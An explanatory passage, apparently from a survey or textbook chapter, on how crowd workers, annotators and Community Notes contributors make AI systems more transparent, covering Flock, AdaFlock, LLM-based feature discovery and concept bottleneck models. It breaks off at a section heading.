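# How human participants make crowdsourced and hybrid AI systems more transparent

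## What human participants do in an AI system, and what transparency means

Many AI systems rely on people to label the examples a model learns from, correct its output, or take over cases it handles badly. People do some of this work during development and some each time the system runs. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama et al., 2022) uses the term *human computation* for enlisting people, often large numbers of strangers, to work on problems that AI cannot solve alone. Two early examples are reCAPTCHA, which hid recognition tasks in the test that visitors pass to enter a website, and VizWiz, in which people helped answer visually impaired users' questions about pictures.

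Human contributions can make an automated decision easier to follow, because a person can name a factor or write down a reason, whereas a modern model's calculations are long lists of numbers. But human contributions cost money and contain mistakes. How much they help depends on what the person does and what transparency means.

A *human-in-the-loop system* is one in which people do some of the steps that lead to its output, during training or while it runs. A *hybrid system* is one whose output combines human judgments with a model's predictions. If a model learns from a thousand news claims labeled by people and then works alone, the system is human-in-the-loop but not hybrid. It becomes hybrid if its answer about a new claim also uses a person's judgment of that claim. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) describes a simple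 hybrid in which a person gives one label for an image, a model gives a probability for every possible label, and a formula combines the two. On two sets of images, the combined answers had fewer errors on average than those of the person or the model alone. A *crowd worker* is a person who does small paid tasks online, usually without knowing what system the work is for.

### One claim and the people around it

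Suppose a post on a social network claims that a city's tap water failed a safety test last week, and a system has to decide whether the claim is false. The system usually starts by retrieving evidence, which *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) describes as information beyond the claim, such as text, tables or images. It then predicts whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes the claim, called its stance, and combines the stances into a verdict. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) points out that such a verdict holds only relative to the documents the system found. If the city released its test results only as a scanned letter that the system cannot read, the system cannot detect that this evidence is missing.

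The component that produces the verdict is a *classifier*, a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes (here "false" and "not false"), usually by computing a probability for each class. A *feature* is a property of the case that the classifier uses, such as the number of exclamation marks in the post. A *label* is the answer someone attaches to an example, and the classifier learns by adjusting its calculations until its outputs match the labels on many examples. *Accuracy* is the share of cases the classifier gets right. It can be misleading when one class is rare. If 90 of 100 claims are true, a program that answers "true" every time is 90% accurate but catches no false claims.

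People can contribute before any model exists by naming features for it to use. For news, *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (2023) lists candidate features such as the article's title, writing style and emotional language. Naming features is easy, but somebody then has to record them for every article. The same paper describes a dataset in which six trained annotators marked 28 indicators per article but covered only 40 articles, too few to train a classifier well.

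Participants also label the data that AI systems learn from. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, 2020) collected more than 4,000 credibility ratings of 50 articles about climate science from journalism students, workers on the freelance marketplace Upwork, journalists and scientists. The experts disagreed because journalists and scientists applied different criteria. A classifier trained on the journalists' labels could therefore look inaccurate to the scientists, since accuracy depends on whose standard defines "correct".

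Once the system is running, a person can correct its intermediate results. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) presents a tool that splits each sentence of a text into small claims and shows users the web evidence for each claim and whether it predicts that the evidence supports the claim. Users can exclude types of source, and the tool then recomputes each sentence's credibility score, a number from 0 to 1. A reader who noticed that the evidence for the water claim came mostly from blogs repeating the original post could exclude blogs and see the new score.

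People can also give a *rationale*, which is the reason or evidence for a label. Someone who labels the water claim false, for example, might link to the laboratory's published results. Community Notes is a large working example. Users of the social network X write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. In February 2026 X added a version in which the language model Grok drafts a note and then revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of such notes up to early May, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Suggestions that corrected facts or added context were the most likely to reach the next version, while complaints based on a subjective reading of policy rarely did. Raters tended to find notes more helpful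 as revision went on, especially after a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim. That last finding is only suggestive, because it comes from 285 observed revisions with no control group.

A suggestion like this fixes one note, whereas a person describing a failure looks across many outputs and identifies a pattern, such as the system repeatedly marking satire as false. Developers can then search for other instances and change the training data.

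People can also judge the cases on which the model is unsure. If the classifier gives the water claim a 0.52 probability of being false, the system can pass it to a person. This works only if the person knows something that the model lacks. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) tested this on a related task, telling truthful statements from lies. On cases with probabilities within 0.10 of the 0.50 threshold, the classifier alone scored 0.62, and people who could overrule it scored 0.55. People brought no visible gain on these cases, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiment does not show that they did harm.

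Finally, people can check the finished output. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. X has worked this way since it admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the scheme at the AI company SpaceXAI, report the company's own figures for June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Their AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that raters found helpful enough for broad display. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written helpful notes. AI now does much of the drafting, and people increasingly serve as the final check.

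Readers also check outputs. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied 22 people who examined an article's statistical claims with AI help. Some read the AI's conclusion first and then confirmed it by hand, some checked by hand before reading the AI's conclusion, and some did both at once. They relied mainly on charts of the underlying data to audit the AI.

### Three senses of transparency

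A reader who asks for a transparent verdict on the tap water may want any of three things. *Disclosure* means that people know what steps led to a decision and who or what carried them out. *Inspectability* means that people can look at the factors behind the decision in a readable form. *Understanding* means that people can show in a test that they grasp how the system behaves, for example by predicting its verdict on a new claim or noticing when a verdict is wrong.

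A system can disclose who took part in a verdict without explaining how it was reached. If a line under the verdict reads "drafted by AI, approved by twelve contributors", the reader knows who took part but not which evidence counted. Community Notes discloses this kind of information when it marks AI-written notes with purple text on the rating form and on the note's own page.

Suppose the system instead displays four sources, each marked "supports" or "refutes" and accompanied by a score for its reputation. *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* (2022) studied an interface much like this one. A reader can inspect and dispute any of these factors. But the system provides inspectability without disclosure if it doesn't show whether a model, an employee or a hurried crowd worker assigned the marks.

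A system can publish its data and code and still leave its users baffled. X publishes the rating data of Community Notes and the code that scores the notes. As De and colleagues explain, the scoring model treats each rating as a combination of a general baseline, the note's helpfulness score, and the individual rater's tendencies. If forty like-minded people praise a note and people of other views reject it, the model can attribute much of the praise to the raters' shared leaning, and the note's score stays low. Anyone can read the code, but it would take a test to find out whether a contributor who has read it can predict which of two notes will pass.

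Conversely, a regular user who has seen several hundred verdicts may correctly predict that the system rejects claims without a named source, even though she has never learned who labels the data or looked at the system's features. Her understanding may fail as soon as the system changes, because she would not know about the change. A test of understanding therefore does not replace the other two senses of transparency, but it does show whether anyone has understood what a system discloses and displays.

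### How requesters buy judgments

For two decades the best-known source of paid judgments was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies and researchers ("requesters") posted small tasks and set the reward for each. According to Amazon's *Pricing* page, Amazon added a fee of 20% of the reward, with a minimum of one cent per completed task, and a further 20% if ten or more workers were to do the same task. At a reward of five cents, three verdicts on the water claim would have cost 18 cents, and a thousand such claims $180. With ten workers per claim, the thousand claims would have cost $700.

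Requesters paid for repetition because individual workers err, and some click at random to collect the reward. AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, gives three workers per item as its example and notes that extra workers may improve labels on complex jobs while making no difference on simple ones. The rule that turns several people's judgments into one is called *aggregation*, and the simplest rule is a majority vote. If each of three workers is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

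$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

With five workers, the figure rises to about 84%. The gain depends on both conditions. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, a vote of three is right about 35% of the time. More votes also add very little if all the workers have read the same false rumour about the water.

Requesters therefore also try to measure how reliable workers are. Kashima and colleagues describe the common methods: admitting only people whose past work requesters have mostly approved, mixing in tasks with known answers, and giving more weight to the votes of accurate workers. A worker who gets almost all the known-answer tasks wrong can still be useful, since he has probably misread the instructions and the requester can reverse his answers.

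### Where crowd work stands

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, at first to help label the product data on its own retail site, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. It named the platform after a chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside, which suits labour that users of the finished product rarely see. More than 500,000 workers signed up over the years. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who relied on the platform as a full-time job, calls the work typically underpaid. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that access for new customers ended on 30 July 2026, and mentions a 2023 study that found many workers using language models for their tasks. Amazon announced the closure in late August, and its *Closure FAQs* (2026)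 confirm that the platform shut permanently on 30 September.

Amazon appears to have cut two connected services off from Mechanical Turk's public crowd without shutting them down. SageMaker Ground Truth lets companies organise the labelling of training data, and Amazon Augmented AI sends a model's outputs to people for review. Amazon states that the closure "also applies" to both, but the only change it specifies is that customers can no longer choose Mechanical Turk workers. The Decoder reported that both services stopped taking new customers on 30 July. AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, in a version from the same date, allowed existing customers to continue, and they could already use their own staff and contractors or a labelling company instead of the Mechanical Turk crowd.

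Other companies now recruit workers for AI training, including Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, according to TechRadar. The Decoder describes a shift towards specialised vendors, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, that employ vetted experts to handle difficult cases and judge quality. Much of the older research on crowds and AI instead used anonymous Mechanical Turk workers, paid a few cents a task. Nobody can now repeat those experiments on the same platform, and their price and accuracy figures come from a labour market that no longer exists.

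## Crowd workers name the features a model uses

Flock, a system built at Stanford University, pays crowd workers to name features and record them for every case. A learning algorithm then sets the weight of each feature. The features are plain questions, such as "Is this article well-organized or structured?", so a reader can inspect the factors behind a prediction.

### From a comparison to a question

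In *Flock* (Cheng and Bernstein, 2015), a user describes a prediction task in words and uploads examples with known labels. The user can also add machine features, which are properties a program can compute, such as the number of people who edited a Wikipedia article. Flock then posts small tasks on CrowdFlower, a marketplace similar to Mechanical Turk.

Flock shows each worker two randomly chosen examples, one from each class, such as a true post and a false post about tap water. The labels are hidden, and the worker guesses which is which and writes down how the two differ. An early version showed the labels and asked only how the examples differed, but workers reasoned more deeply when they had to guess. With 100 pairs and three workers per pair, Flock collects 300 suggestions.

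Many of the workers' remarks repeat each other. Flock splits them into single points, for instance at sentence breaks and at the word "and", and sorts the points into 50 groups with similar wording. Workers then write three candidate yes/no questions for each group, and other workers vote for the best one. In a task about spotting liars on video, one group contained several remarks about shifty eyes, and a worker proposed "Is this person shifting their eyes a lot?" The user can edit or delete the winning questions and add new ones.

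Three workers then answer every question for every example, and the majority answer counts. The user chooses the algorithm that learns from the answers:

- A decision tree asks one question at a time and follows a different branch for each answer until it reaches a class.
- A random forest averages many such trees.
- Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Flock can also use a small tree of crowd questions to divide the cases into groups, and then fit a separate regression on machine features within each group.

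When one leaf of a decision tree misclassifies more than 2.5% of all training examples, Flock can ask workers for new comparisons of only the examples in that leaf. This helped when classifying Wikipedia articles by quality. The machine features detected visible faults such as missing citations, but the tree did badly on pages without such faults. Workers who compared those pages named properties of the content instead, such as its level of detail.

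### Why workers compare examples

Asking people directly for useful features works badly. When Cheng and Bernstein asked workers what gives a joke popular appeal, the workers gave answers like "it makes me laugh". Earlier psychology experiments suggested that comparing examples would help, because it leads people to notice deeper structure instead of the surface details they tend to notice in a single example.

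In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) asked ten workers to tag ten videos from a dictionary of American Sign Language, all showing the same bearded man in a grey sweatshirt. The workers produced 33 tags, mostly about his hair, his clothes and the fact that he was gesturing. Every tag fitted all ten videos, so none distinguished one sign from another.

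Workers are good at noticing differences but poor at judging which ones matter. Cheng and Bernstein had ten workers per task rank ten questions by importance, then compared the rankings with how strongly each question's answer correlated with the correct label. Across the six tasks, agreement ranged from −0.18 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Repetition was the best single predictor of whether a joke was popular, but workers on average ranked it last. Workers' poor judgment of importance is the main argument for letting an algorithm decide how much weight each feature gets.

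### Six prediction tasks

Cheng and Bernstein tested Flock on 400 Wikipedia articles and on 200 examples for each of five other tasks. Both classes were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. Workers produced an average of about 42 questions per task, and the evaluation used ten of them, picked at random. The table gives the accuracy of each method. The "simple machine features" (pairs of adjacent words for text, colour patterns for paintings) need no programming, while the researchers wrote the "custom" ones themselves.

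| Task | Workers guess the answer | Simple machine features | Custom machine features | Workers' questions | Questions and machine features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley painting | 64% | 69% | – | 74% | 77% |
| Honest or fake hotel review | 65% | 87% | – | 72% | 92% |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78% | 72% | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58% | 56% | – | 63% | 65% |
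| Answer chosen as best on StackExchange | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Truth or lie on video | 53% | – | – | 61% | – |

Workers' questions did better than workers' guesses on five tasks and tied on Wikipedia. The same kind of people supplied both, so the gain probably comes from the weighing. The lie-detection result is the most striking, because workers who guessed directly were close to chance. But the gap between 53% and 61% amounts to only 16 videos, and the gap between the last two columns for jokes amounts to four jokes.

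The questions did not always beat machine features. On hotel reviews they scored 72%, while word pairs alone scored 87%. Adding machine features to the questions raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, or about 4 points when the hotel reviews are excluded.

The reviews also show that a more accurate model can be harder to inspect. The 92% model combined ten readable questions with a very large set of word pairs, each with its own weight. A reader can see from the questions that, for example, honest reviews more often mention negative aspects of the stay, but would still miss much of what determines the prediction.

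### The price of asking people every time

Flock's setup is cheap. The 300 suggestions cost about six cents each, or roughly $20 in total, and turning them into 50 questions costs about $15. Answering the questions is the expensive part. Three votes at one cent each make three cents per answer, so the total cost in dollars for $Q$ questions and $N$ cases is about

$$35 + 0.03 \times Q \times N$$

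Asking all 50 questions costs $1.50 per case, so a training set of 200 examples costs $300. The spending continues after training, because the model cannot classify a new case until people have answered the questions about it. Classifying a thousand new claims about tap water would cost another $1,500, while getting three direct verdicts on each claim, at one cent per verdict, would cost $30.

Using ten questions, as the evaluation did, lowers the price to 30 cents per case. Cheng and Bernstein paid for more votes than the basic price covers, about 1,200 per question, which cost $12. Finding the questions cost another $35, bringing the total to $155 per task. Collecting answers for 200 examples took 2.8 hours on average, so the method can't be used in a system that has to respond immediately.

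One way to stop paying workers is to train a program to imitate their answers. Cheng and Bernstein tried this on Wikipedia articles, using the workers' answers for 200 articles to predict their answers for another 800. The programs matched the workers 84% of the time, but they averaged only 0.61 on a measure that corrects for how common each answer is, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For some questions, such as whether an article had reputable references, they did no better than chance. A quality classifier that used only the imitated answers scored 74%, and adding machine features raised it to 79%, compared with 84% for the system with real answers.

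A cheaper compromise is to ask workers for one overall guess and use it as a feature alongside the machine features. On the paintings, this scored 72%, against 77% for the full system. It also drops the readable questions, so workers no longer report details such as brushstrokes or lilies.

### Choosing which examples to compare

Flock picks its pairs at random, so workers keep noticing the same obvious differences. Zou and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that chooses new examples based on the features already found. A worker sees three examples and names a feature that two of them share and the third lacks. Other workers then mark which examples in the whole collection have that feature. The algorithm then skips every set of three that a known feature splits two to one.

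Suppose the collection is photographs of faces, half of them men. Three random faces include both sexes 75% of the time, so workers can keep answering "male" or "female". Once the algorithm has those two features, it shows only sets of three men or three women, so workers have to name another feature, such as a beard or glasses.

The savings can be very large in theory. Take features that are independent of one another, each present in a share $p$ of the examples. The chance that a given feature splits a random set of three in the required way is

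$$q = 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is 3/8 when $p$ is one half. While any feature remains undiscovered, the adaptive method needs at most $1/q$ comparisons on average to find another, or about 53 comparisons for 20 features. If workers always name the most conspicuous difference, random sets need at least $1.6^{19}$ comparisons on average, about 7,500, because the least conspicuous feature comes up only when no other feature splits the set. These figures assume an unlimited supply of examples and leave out the work of marking features.

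The measured savings were smaller but still clear. Zou and colleagues ran 35 comparisons on Mechanical Turk for each of three collections of 100 items: sign-language videos, faces, and a mix of ties, tiles and flags. They counted a feature only if it differed from every other counted feature on at least 10% of the items and was not present in nearly all or nearly none of them. Adaptive sets of three yielded an average of 24.5 features for the videos, 25.3 for the faces and 19 for the mix. Random sets of three yielded 12.5, 18.7 and 14, and tagging single items yielded 9, 13 and 12. Adaptively chosen pairs yielded about as few features as tagging, because a few good features soon separated every pair and no pairs were left to ask about. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

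Zou and colleagues also found a cheaper way to collect answers. They showed workers one feature with all the items at once, and the workers ticked the items that had it, which took less than a second per item. In earlier work, such answers had cost about a tenth of a cent each, a tenth of the price per answer in Flock. The method suits pictures that people can judge at a glance, but it would not help much with long articles.

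A distinctive feature can still be useless for the prediction at hand. Whether a man wears glasses says little about whether he is lying. Takahama, Baba and colleagues (2018), in *AdaFlock*, therefore choose examples that the current classifier gets wrong. They borrow the idea from boosting, a technique that trains a series of classifiers, each concentrating on the errors of those before it. AdaFlock draws training examples at random and keeps each one with probability

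$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{yH}}$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, written as +1 or −1, and $H$ is the current score, whose sign gives the predicted class. An example has a 12% chance of being kept if the classifier is confidently right ($yH = 2$) and an 88% chance if it is confidently wrong ($yH = −2$). Workers look at the kept examples from both classes and write questions that separate them, and other workers answer these questions for the whole training set. A new classifier learns from the answers and joins a weighted vote with the earlier ones. Its weight is larger the better it does on the hard examples.

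In an earlier version from 2017, Takahama and colleagues had AdaFlock collect ten questions in each of ten rounds and compared it with collecting all 100 at once, as Flock does. On 200 test paintings by Monet and Sisley, AdaFlock was 82.0% accurate and the single batch 75.5%. On 200 videos of genuine and posed smiles, accuracy was 78.0% and 71.5%, respectively. Workers who guessed were right on 72.0% of the smiles, so the single batch did no better than guessing. Some useful questions appeared only in later rounds. In the fifth round on paintings, workers asked whether the picture shows the ground, which suggests a Sisley, and accuracy rose by 10 points.

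AdaFlock matched the single batch after two or three rounds, using 20 or 30 questions instead of 100. At Flock's prices, this would cut the cost of a new case from $3 to between 60 and 90 cents. Running all ten rounds would bring the cost back to $3 and produce a model that is harder to read than a single tree, because it combines ten classifiers, each with ten questions, through a weighted vote.

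### When workers add no new information

Not every form of crowd contribution helps. In *High Dimensional Human Guided Machine Learning*, Holloway and Marks (2016) showed Mechanical Turk workers scatterplots of two columns from a data table, with points from two classes, and asked them to draw boxes around regions that belonged mostly to one class. Each worker's drawing became a feature. For each case, the feature's value was the drawing's measured accuracy if the case fell inside one of the boxes, and zero otherwise. Holloway and Marks then trained XGBoost, a widely used algorithm that combines many decision trees, either on these features or on the columns the workers had seen.

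The drawings came out slightly ahead on one artificial dataset, with 65.5% against 65.0%. They lost on the four real ones:

- home insurance quotes: 72.3% against 79.5%
- credit risk: 71.7% against 76.2%
- grant applications: 51.2% against 54.2%
- used-car auctions: 48.1% against 52.1%, with both close to chance

Holloway and Marks call the two approaches comparable and suggest that the drawings perform worse because they discard detail. A box records only the range a value falls in.

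People are most likely to improve a model when they can perceive something its data leave out, which helps explain the contrast with Flock. Flock's workers watched videos and reported shifting eyes, which no machine feature in that experiment recorded. The workers who drew boxes could only summarise numbers that XGBoost already had.

### Language models in place of the crowd

That condition has become harder to meet, because language models can now read a text, propose questions about it and answer them. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, carry out something close to Flock's procedure without workers. A language model compares two items and states in free text how they differ and which one is stronger on each point. A second request groups these remarks into features. A statistical model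 then estimates every item's score on every feature. If the language model mentions a feature, the chance that it names the first item as stronger is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta + \beta)}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two items' scores and $\beta$ is the model's general preference for whichever item comes first. Estimating $\beta$ separately keeps this bias out of the scores. The statistical model also uses silence as evidence, since a feature is less likely to come up when the two items hardly differ on it.

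Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters in which they had planted 16 relevant features. It recovered all 16 for $3.45, including the cost of scoring every letter. Giving a strong language model all the letters and asking it directly for features recovered 13 for $0.26. Spending more on scoring, up to $3.42, did not recover the other three. Comparison seems to help language models find differences much as it helps people, although artificial letters with planted features are an easy test.

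The advantage is less clear on real data. Arnaudo and colleagues predicted the successful reply in 800 pairs from a Reddit forum where users say which arguments changed their minds. Their 29 features reached 62.6% accuracy, and the 16 that passed a reliability check reached 62.1%. An older set of 3,205 hand-built features reached 63.8%. Sixteen features that a language model proposed without seeing any of the debates reached 61.3%, and the length of the reply alone reached 59.3%. The margin is about three points either way, so most of these differences may be noise. Asking the language model directly which reply had won gave only 56.9%, similar to Flock's finding that workers' questions led to better predictions than workers' guesses.

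*Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the running cost has fallen. The method predicts which startup founders will build very large companies, which only 1.9% of the founders in the data did. A language model read short profiles of successful and unsuccessful founders and wrote yes/no questions, which a language model then answered for each founder. The final model keeps the best questions, typically eight, and flags a founder who gets enough yes answers, typically six. Answering a few dozen candidate questions for 8,204 founders cost about $21, or a quarter of a cent per founder. Flock's 50 questions cost $1.50 per case, roughly 600 times as much.

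About 10% of the flagged founders succeeded. On a score that combines precision with the share of successes found, counting yes answers did as well as learning a separate weight for each question (0.097 against 0.098). Asking a stronger language model for the prediction directly scored 0.088, which was not statistically distinguishable from counting yes answers. Using readable questions did not measurably reduce accuracy here, but successes were so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

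Human knowledge may still help. When a venture capital investor replaced eight of the machine's questions with new ones, the share of flagged founders who succeeded rose from 10.3% to 16.4%, though the uncertainty range for the gain just includes zero. By contrast, questions written by a more capable language model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.048, half as much as those from the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, apparently because GPT-5.2 produced far fewer distinct questions.

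The main loss is that the answers are checked less. Flock takes the majority answer from three people and tests workers on questions with known answers. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently verified their language model's reading of the profiles, and that their method counts missing information as "no". A reader can see that a founder received seven yes answers out of eight, but would have to check the profile to learn whether those answers are true. The questions can also carry old prejudices, such as a preference for famous universities, but a person who reads the list can find and remove such questions.

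Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, test questions to guard against bad ones. They show a language model part of the data, have it propose replacements for one question at a time, and use the rest of the data to decide whether to keep a replacement. A typical run uses about five questions and five rounds, so the language model answers far fewer questions than in methods that start from a list of hundreds. Testing filters out questions that do not help the prediction, but it does not establish that each answer about each case is right.

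### Whether readers understand the result

None of the four crowd studies tested whether people understood the finished model. Cheng and Bernstein call Flock's models interpretable because the features are in plain language, and they leave a user study to future work. The study they propose would compare Flock with other ways of building a classifier rather than test understanding. Zou and colleagues counted features, while the AdaFlock and scatterplot experiments measured accuracy. The four studies therefore support, at most, the claim that people can inspect these models.

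Even when people can read a model's features, they may not be able to see how the model uses them. In *ClinStructor* (2025), one language model turns doctors' notes into answers to fixed questions, and another makes a prediction from those answers. Users can control which facts enter the prediction, though performance is often somewhat lower. They still cannot see how much any one answer affected the result.

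Feng and colleagues come closer to involving readers, reporting that clinicians at a hospital found their model substantially more interpretable than the existing one. But a clinician with that opinion could still wrongly predict the model's output for the next patient.

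## People inspect and correct a model's concepts

Flock needs people to answer its questions about every new case. A *concept bottleneck model* moves most of this work into training, where it learns to predict the answers itself. These predicted answers are called *concepts*, such as "striped chest" for a bird, and the model computes its final answer from them. People can inspect the predicted concepts and correct any mistakes. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note that the design also underlies systems in which a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision. Rule Forest, the method for picking startup founders, fits that description.

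### How a correction changes the answer

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, describe the model as two functions. An encoder $g$ turns the input $x$, such as a photograph, into a list of concept values, usually between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A simple predictor $f$, typically a weighted sum, turns the concept values into the answer $y$:

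$$y = f(g(x))$$

Take an invented model that tells two species of bird apart by computing

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{striped chest} - 1.5 \times \text{plain sides} - 0.5$$

A positive score means species A and a negative score means species B. Suppose the photograph shows a bird with a striped chest and patterned sides, but the encoder misses the stripes. Both concepts are then 0, the score is −0.5 and the model predicts species B. A person sees the stripes in the photograph and changes the first concept to 1. The predictor runs again, the score becomes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the prediction changes to species A. Changing a concept's value in this way is called an *intervention*.

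Interventions can also make a prediction worse. If the same person wrongly judged the sides to be plain and changed that concept too, the score would drop to 0, exactly on the boundary between the species.

In this example, anyone can read the concept values and the weights, and can work out how a different value would have changed the output. The encoder, however, is normally a neural network, so a reader can see that it missed the stripes but not why.

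Developers can train the encoder and the predictor in several ways. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept labels rather than the encoder's output. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from its output. In joint training, both learn at the same time. The choice affects whether the concept values mean what their names suggest.

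### What readable concepts cost

The encoder can learn a concept only from examples labeled for it. A task with ten concepts therefore needs ten concept labels per example, plus a label for the answer. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts for each of their models, which required 6,384 concept labels for 1,064 emails and 28,470 for 4,745 photographs of birds. Because these labels are expensive, most researchers reuse the same few datasets. Of 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed, 72 used CUB, a collection of about 12,000 bird photographs.

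Making a model base every prediction on a list of concepts can also lower its accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) added concept layers to CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with texts. Their version's accuracy averaged 3.94 points lower than the original CLIP's on datasets it had been trained on, and 9.84 points lower on datasets it had not.

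Whether interventions make up for such a loss depends on the list of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with pictures they generated of fictional robots, whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. An unrestricted neural network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept bottleneck model with the right seven concepts classified 84.5% correctly on its own, and 92.0% after a simulated user had corrected every concept.

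The readable model remained less accurate when its list of concepts was incomplete. The training pictures showed six of the ten robot foot shapes, so Skirzyński and colleagues listed only those six, as human annotators would probably have done. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 85.7% after a simulated user corrected every listed concept. On robots with an unlisted foot shape, the fully corrected model was right only 77% of the time, because users can't correct a concept that isn't on the list.

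Concepts can improve performance when the answer follows from them by a known rule. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check pictures of completed Sudoku boards, which are valid if each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. The models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided and pass the rest to a person. The concept bottleneck model decided 79.8% of the boards and the unrestricted network 2.6%, probably because the network had to learn the whole rule at once. The drawback is that small errors add up. If the encoder misjudges each concept with probability $\epsilon$, the model rejects a valid board with probability

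$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^{27}$$

which is already 24% when $\epsilon$ is 1%. With blurrier pictures, the share of boards the model could decide fell to 58.8%.

Checking concepts still takes people's time. To account for this on the blurry boards, Skirzyński and colleagues calculated the work saved as the share of boards the model decided minus the average share of concepts that people had to check. When people could check up to three concepts on each board the model had left undecided, the model decided 70.6% of the boards and the work saved was 66.6%. Without a limit on checks, it decided 88.5%, but the work saved was still 66.6% because the additional checking offset the gain.

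### Which concept to correct first

If people have time for only a few corrections, it matters where they start. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank the concepts before training. At each step they choose the concept $c$ with the largest value of

$$I(c; y) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} I(c; s)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $S$ is the set of concepts already chosen, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one value tells about another. The first term favours concepts that help to predict the answer, and the second penalises repetition. After "red breast", for instance, "red chest" adds almost nothing, so the method would move on to something like the shape of the beak. The model then learns several predictors at once, one for the first 8 concepts, one for the first 16, and so on, like a set of nested dolls. Someone who has corrected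 16 concepts uses the predictor for 16.

On CUB, which has 200 species and 112 concepts, the uncorrected model was 73.2% accurate. Correcting the first 16 concepts and using the matching predictor raised accuracy to 88.7%, and correcting 32 raised it to 98.5%. With the same corrections, the predictor for all 112 concepts reached only 83.0% and 91.9%, because it had been trained on uncertain values and not on a mixture of certain and uncertain ones.

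The most striking result is probably an artefact. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in predicting whether a face carries the label "attractive" rose from about 80% to nearly 100% after three corrections. Chen and colleagues describe "attractive" as the answer and the remaining attributes as the concepts, but "attractive" comes first in their published ranking of concepts. CelebA has 40 attributes and the model has 40 concepts, so apparently nobody removed the answer from the list. The first correction would then give the model the answer. The next two concepts, a five-o'clock shadow and youth, could not have brought the model close to perfect accuracy, because their mutual information with the answer is 0.002 and 0.081, and about 0.69 would be needed to determine it completely.

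Ordering helped much less on LAD, a varied collection of animals, fruit, vehicles and other objects. With 256 concepts, accuracy began to recover only after about 125 corrections, although it took even longer with a random order.

Chen and colleagues also argue that ordering can make the expected number of corrections grow with the logarithm of the number of concepts $K$, instead of in proportion to $K$. They imagine a person who works in stages, each $r$ times as large as the one before, and stops once the answer is right. If the chance of stopping at a stage shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ from one stage to the next, the expected cost is proportional to

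$$1 + r\gamma + (r\gamma)^2 + \dots$$

with one term per stage. The number of stages grows with the logarithm of $K$, so the cost does too if $r\gamma = 1$. If $r\gamma$ is larger than 1, the later stages dominate and the cost grows as $K^{1 + \log_r \gamma}$. On CUB, Chen and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at 0.96. If that estimate applies to stages that double in size, the cost grows as $K^{0.95}$, which is hardly better than checking everything.

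All of these results come from simulated users who copy the correct value from the dataset and so never make a mistake. On CUB, they may even know more than a real person could. Bogani and colleagues point out that CUB's concept labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a bird seen from behind can still be labeled "striped breast". A person looking at that photograph could not make the correction.

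Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated a fallible expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. On the robots with the complete concept list, one correction by this expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%. When the expert went through all the uncertain concepts, accuracy reached only 86.0%, presumably because some changes replaced right values with wrong ones. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time lowered accuracy slightly, to 83.6%. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. How much a correction helps therefore depends on whether the corrector is reliable on the concepts the encoder tends to get wrong.

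### Two experiments with people

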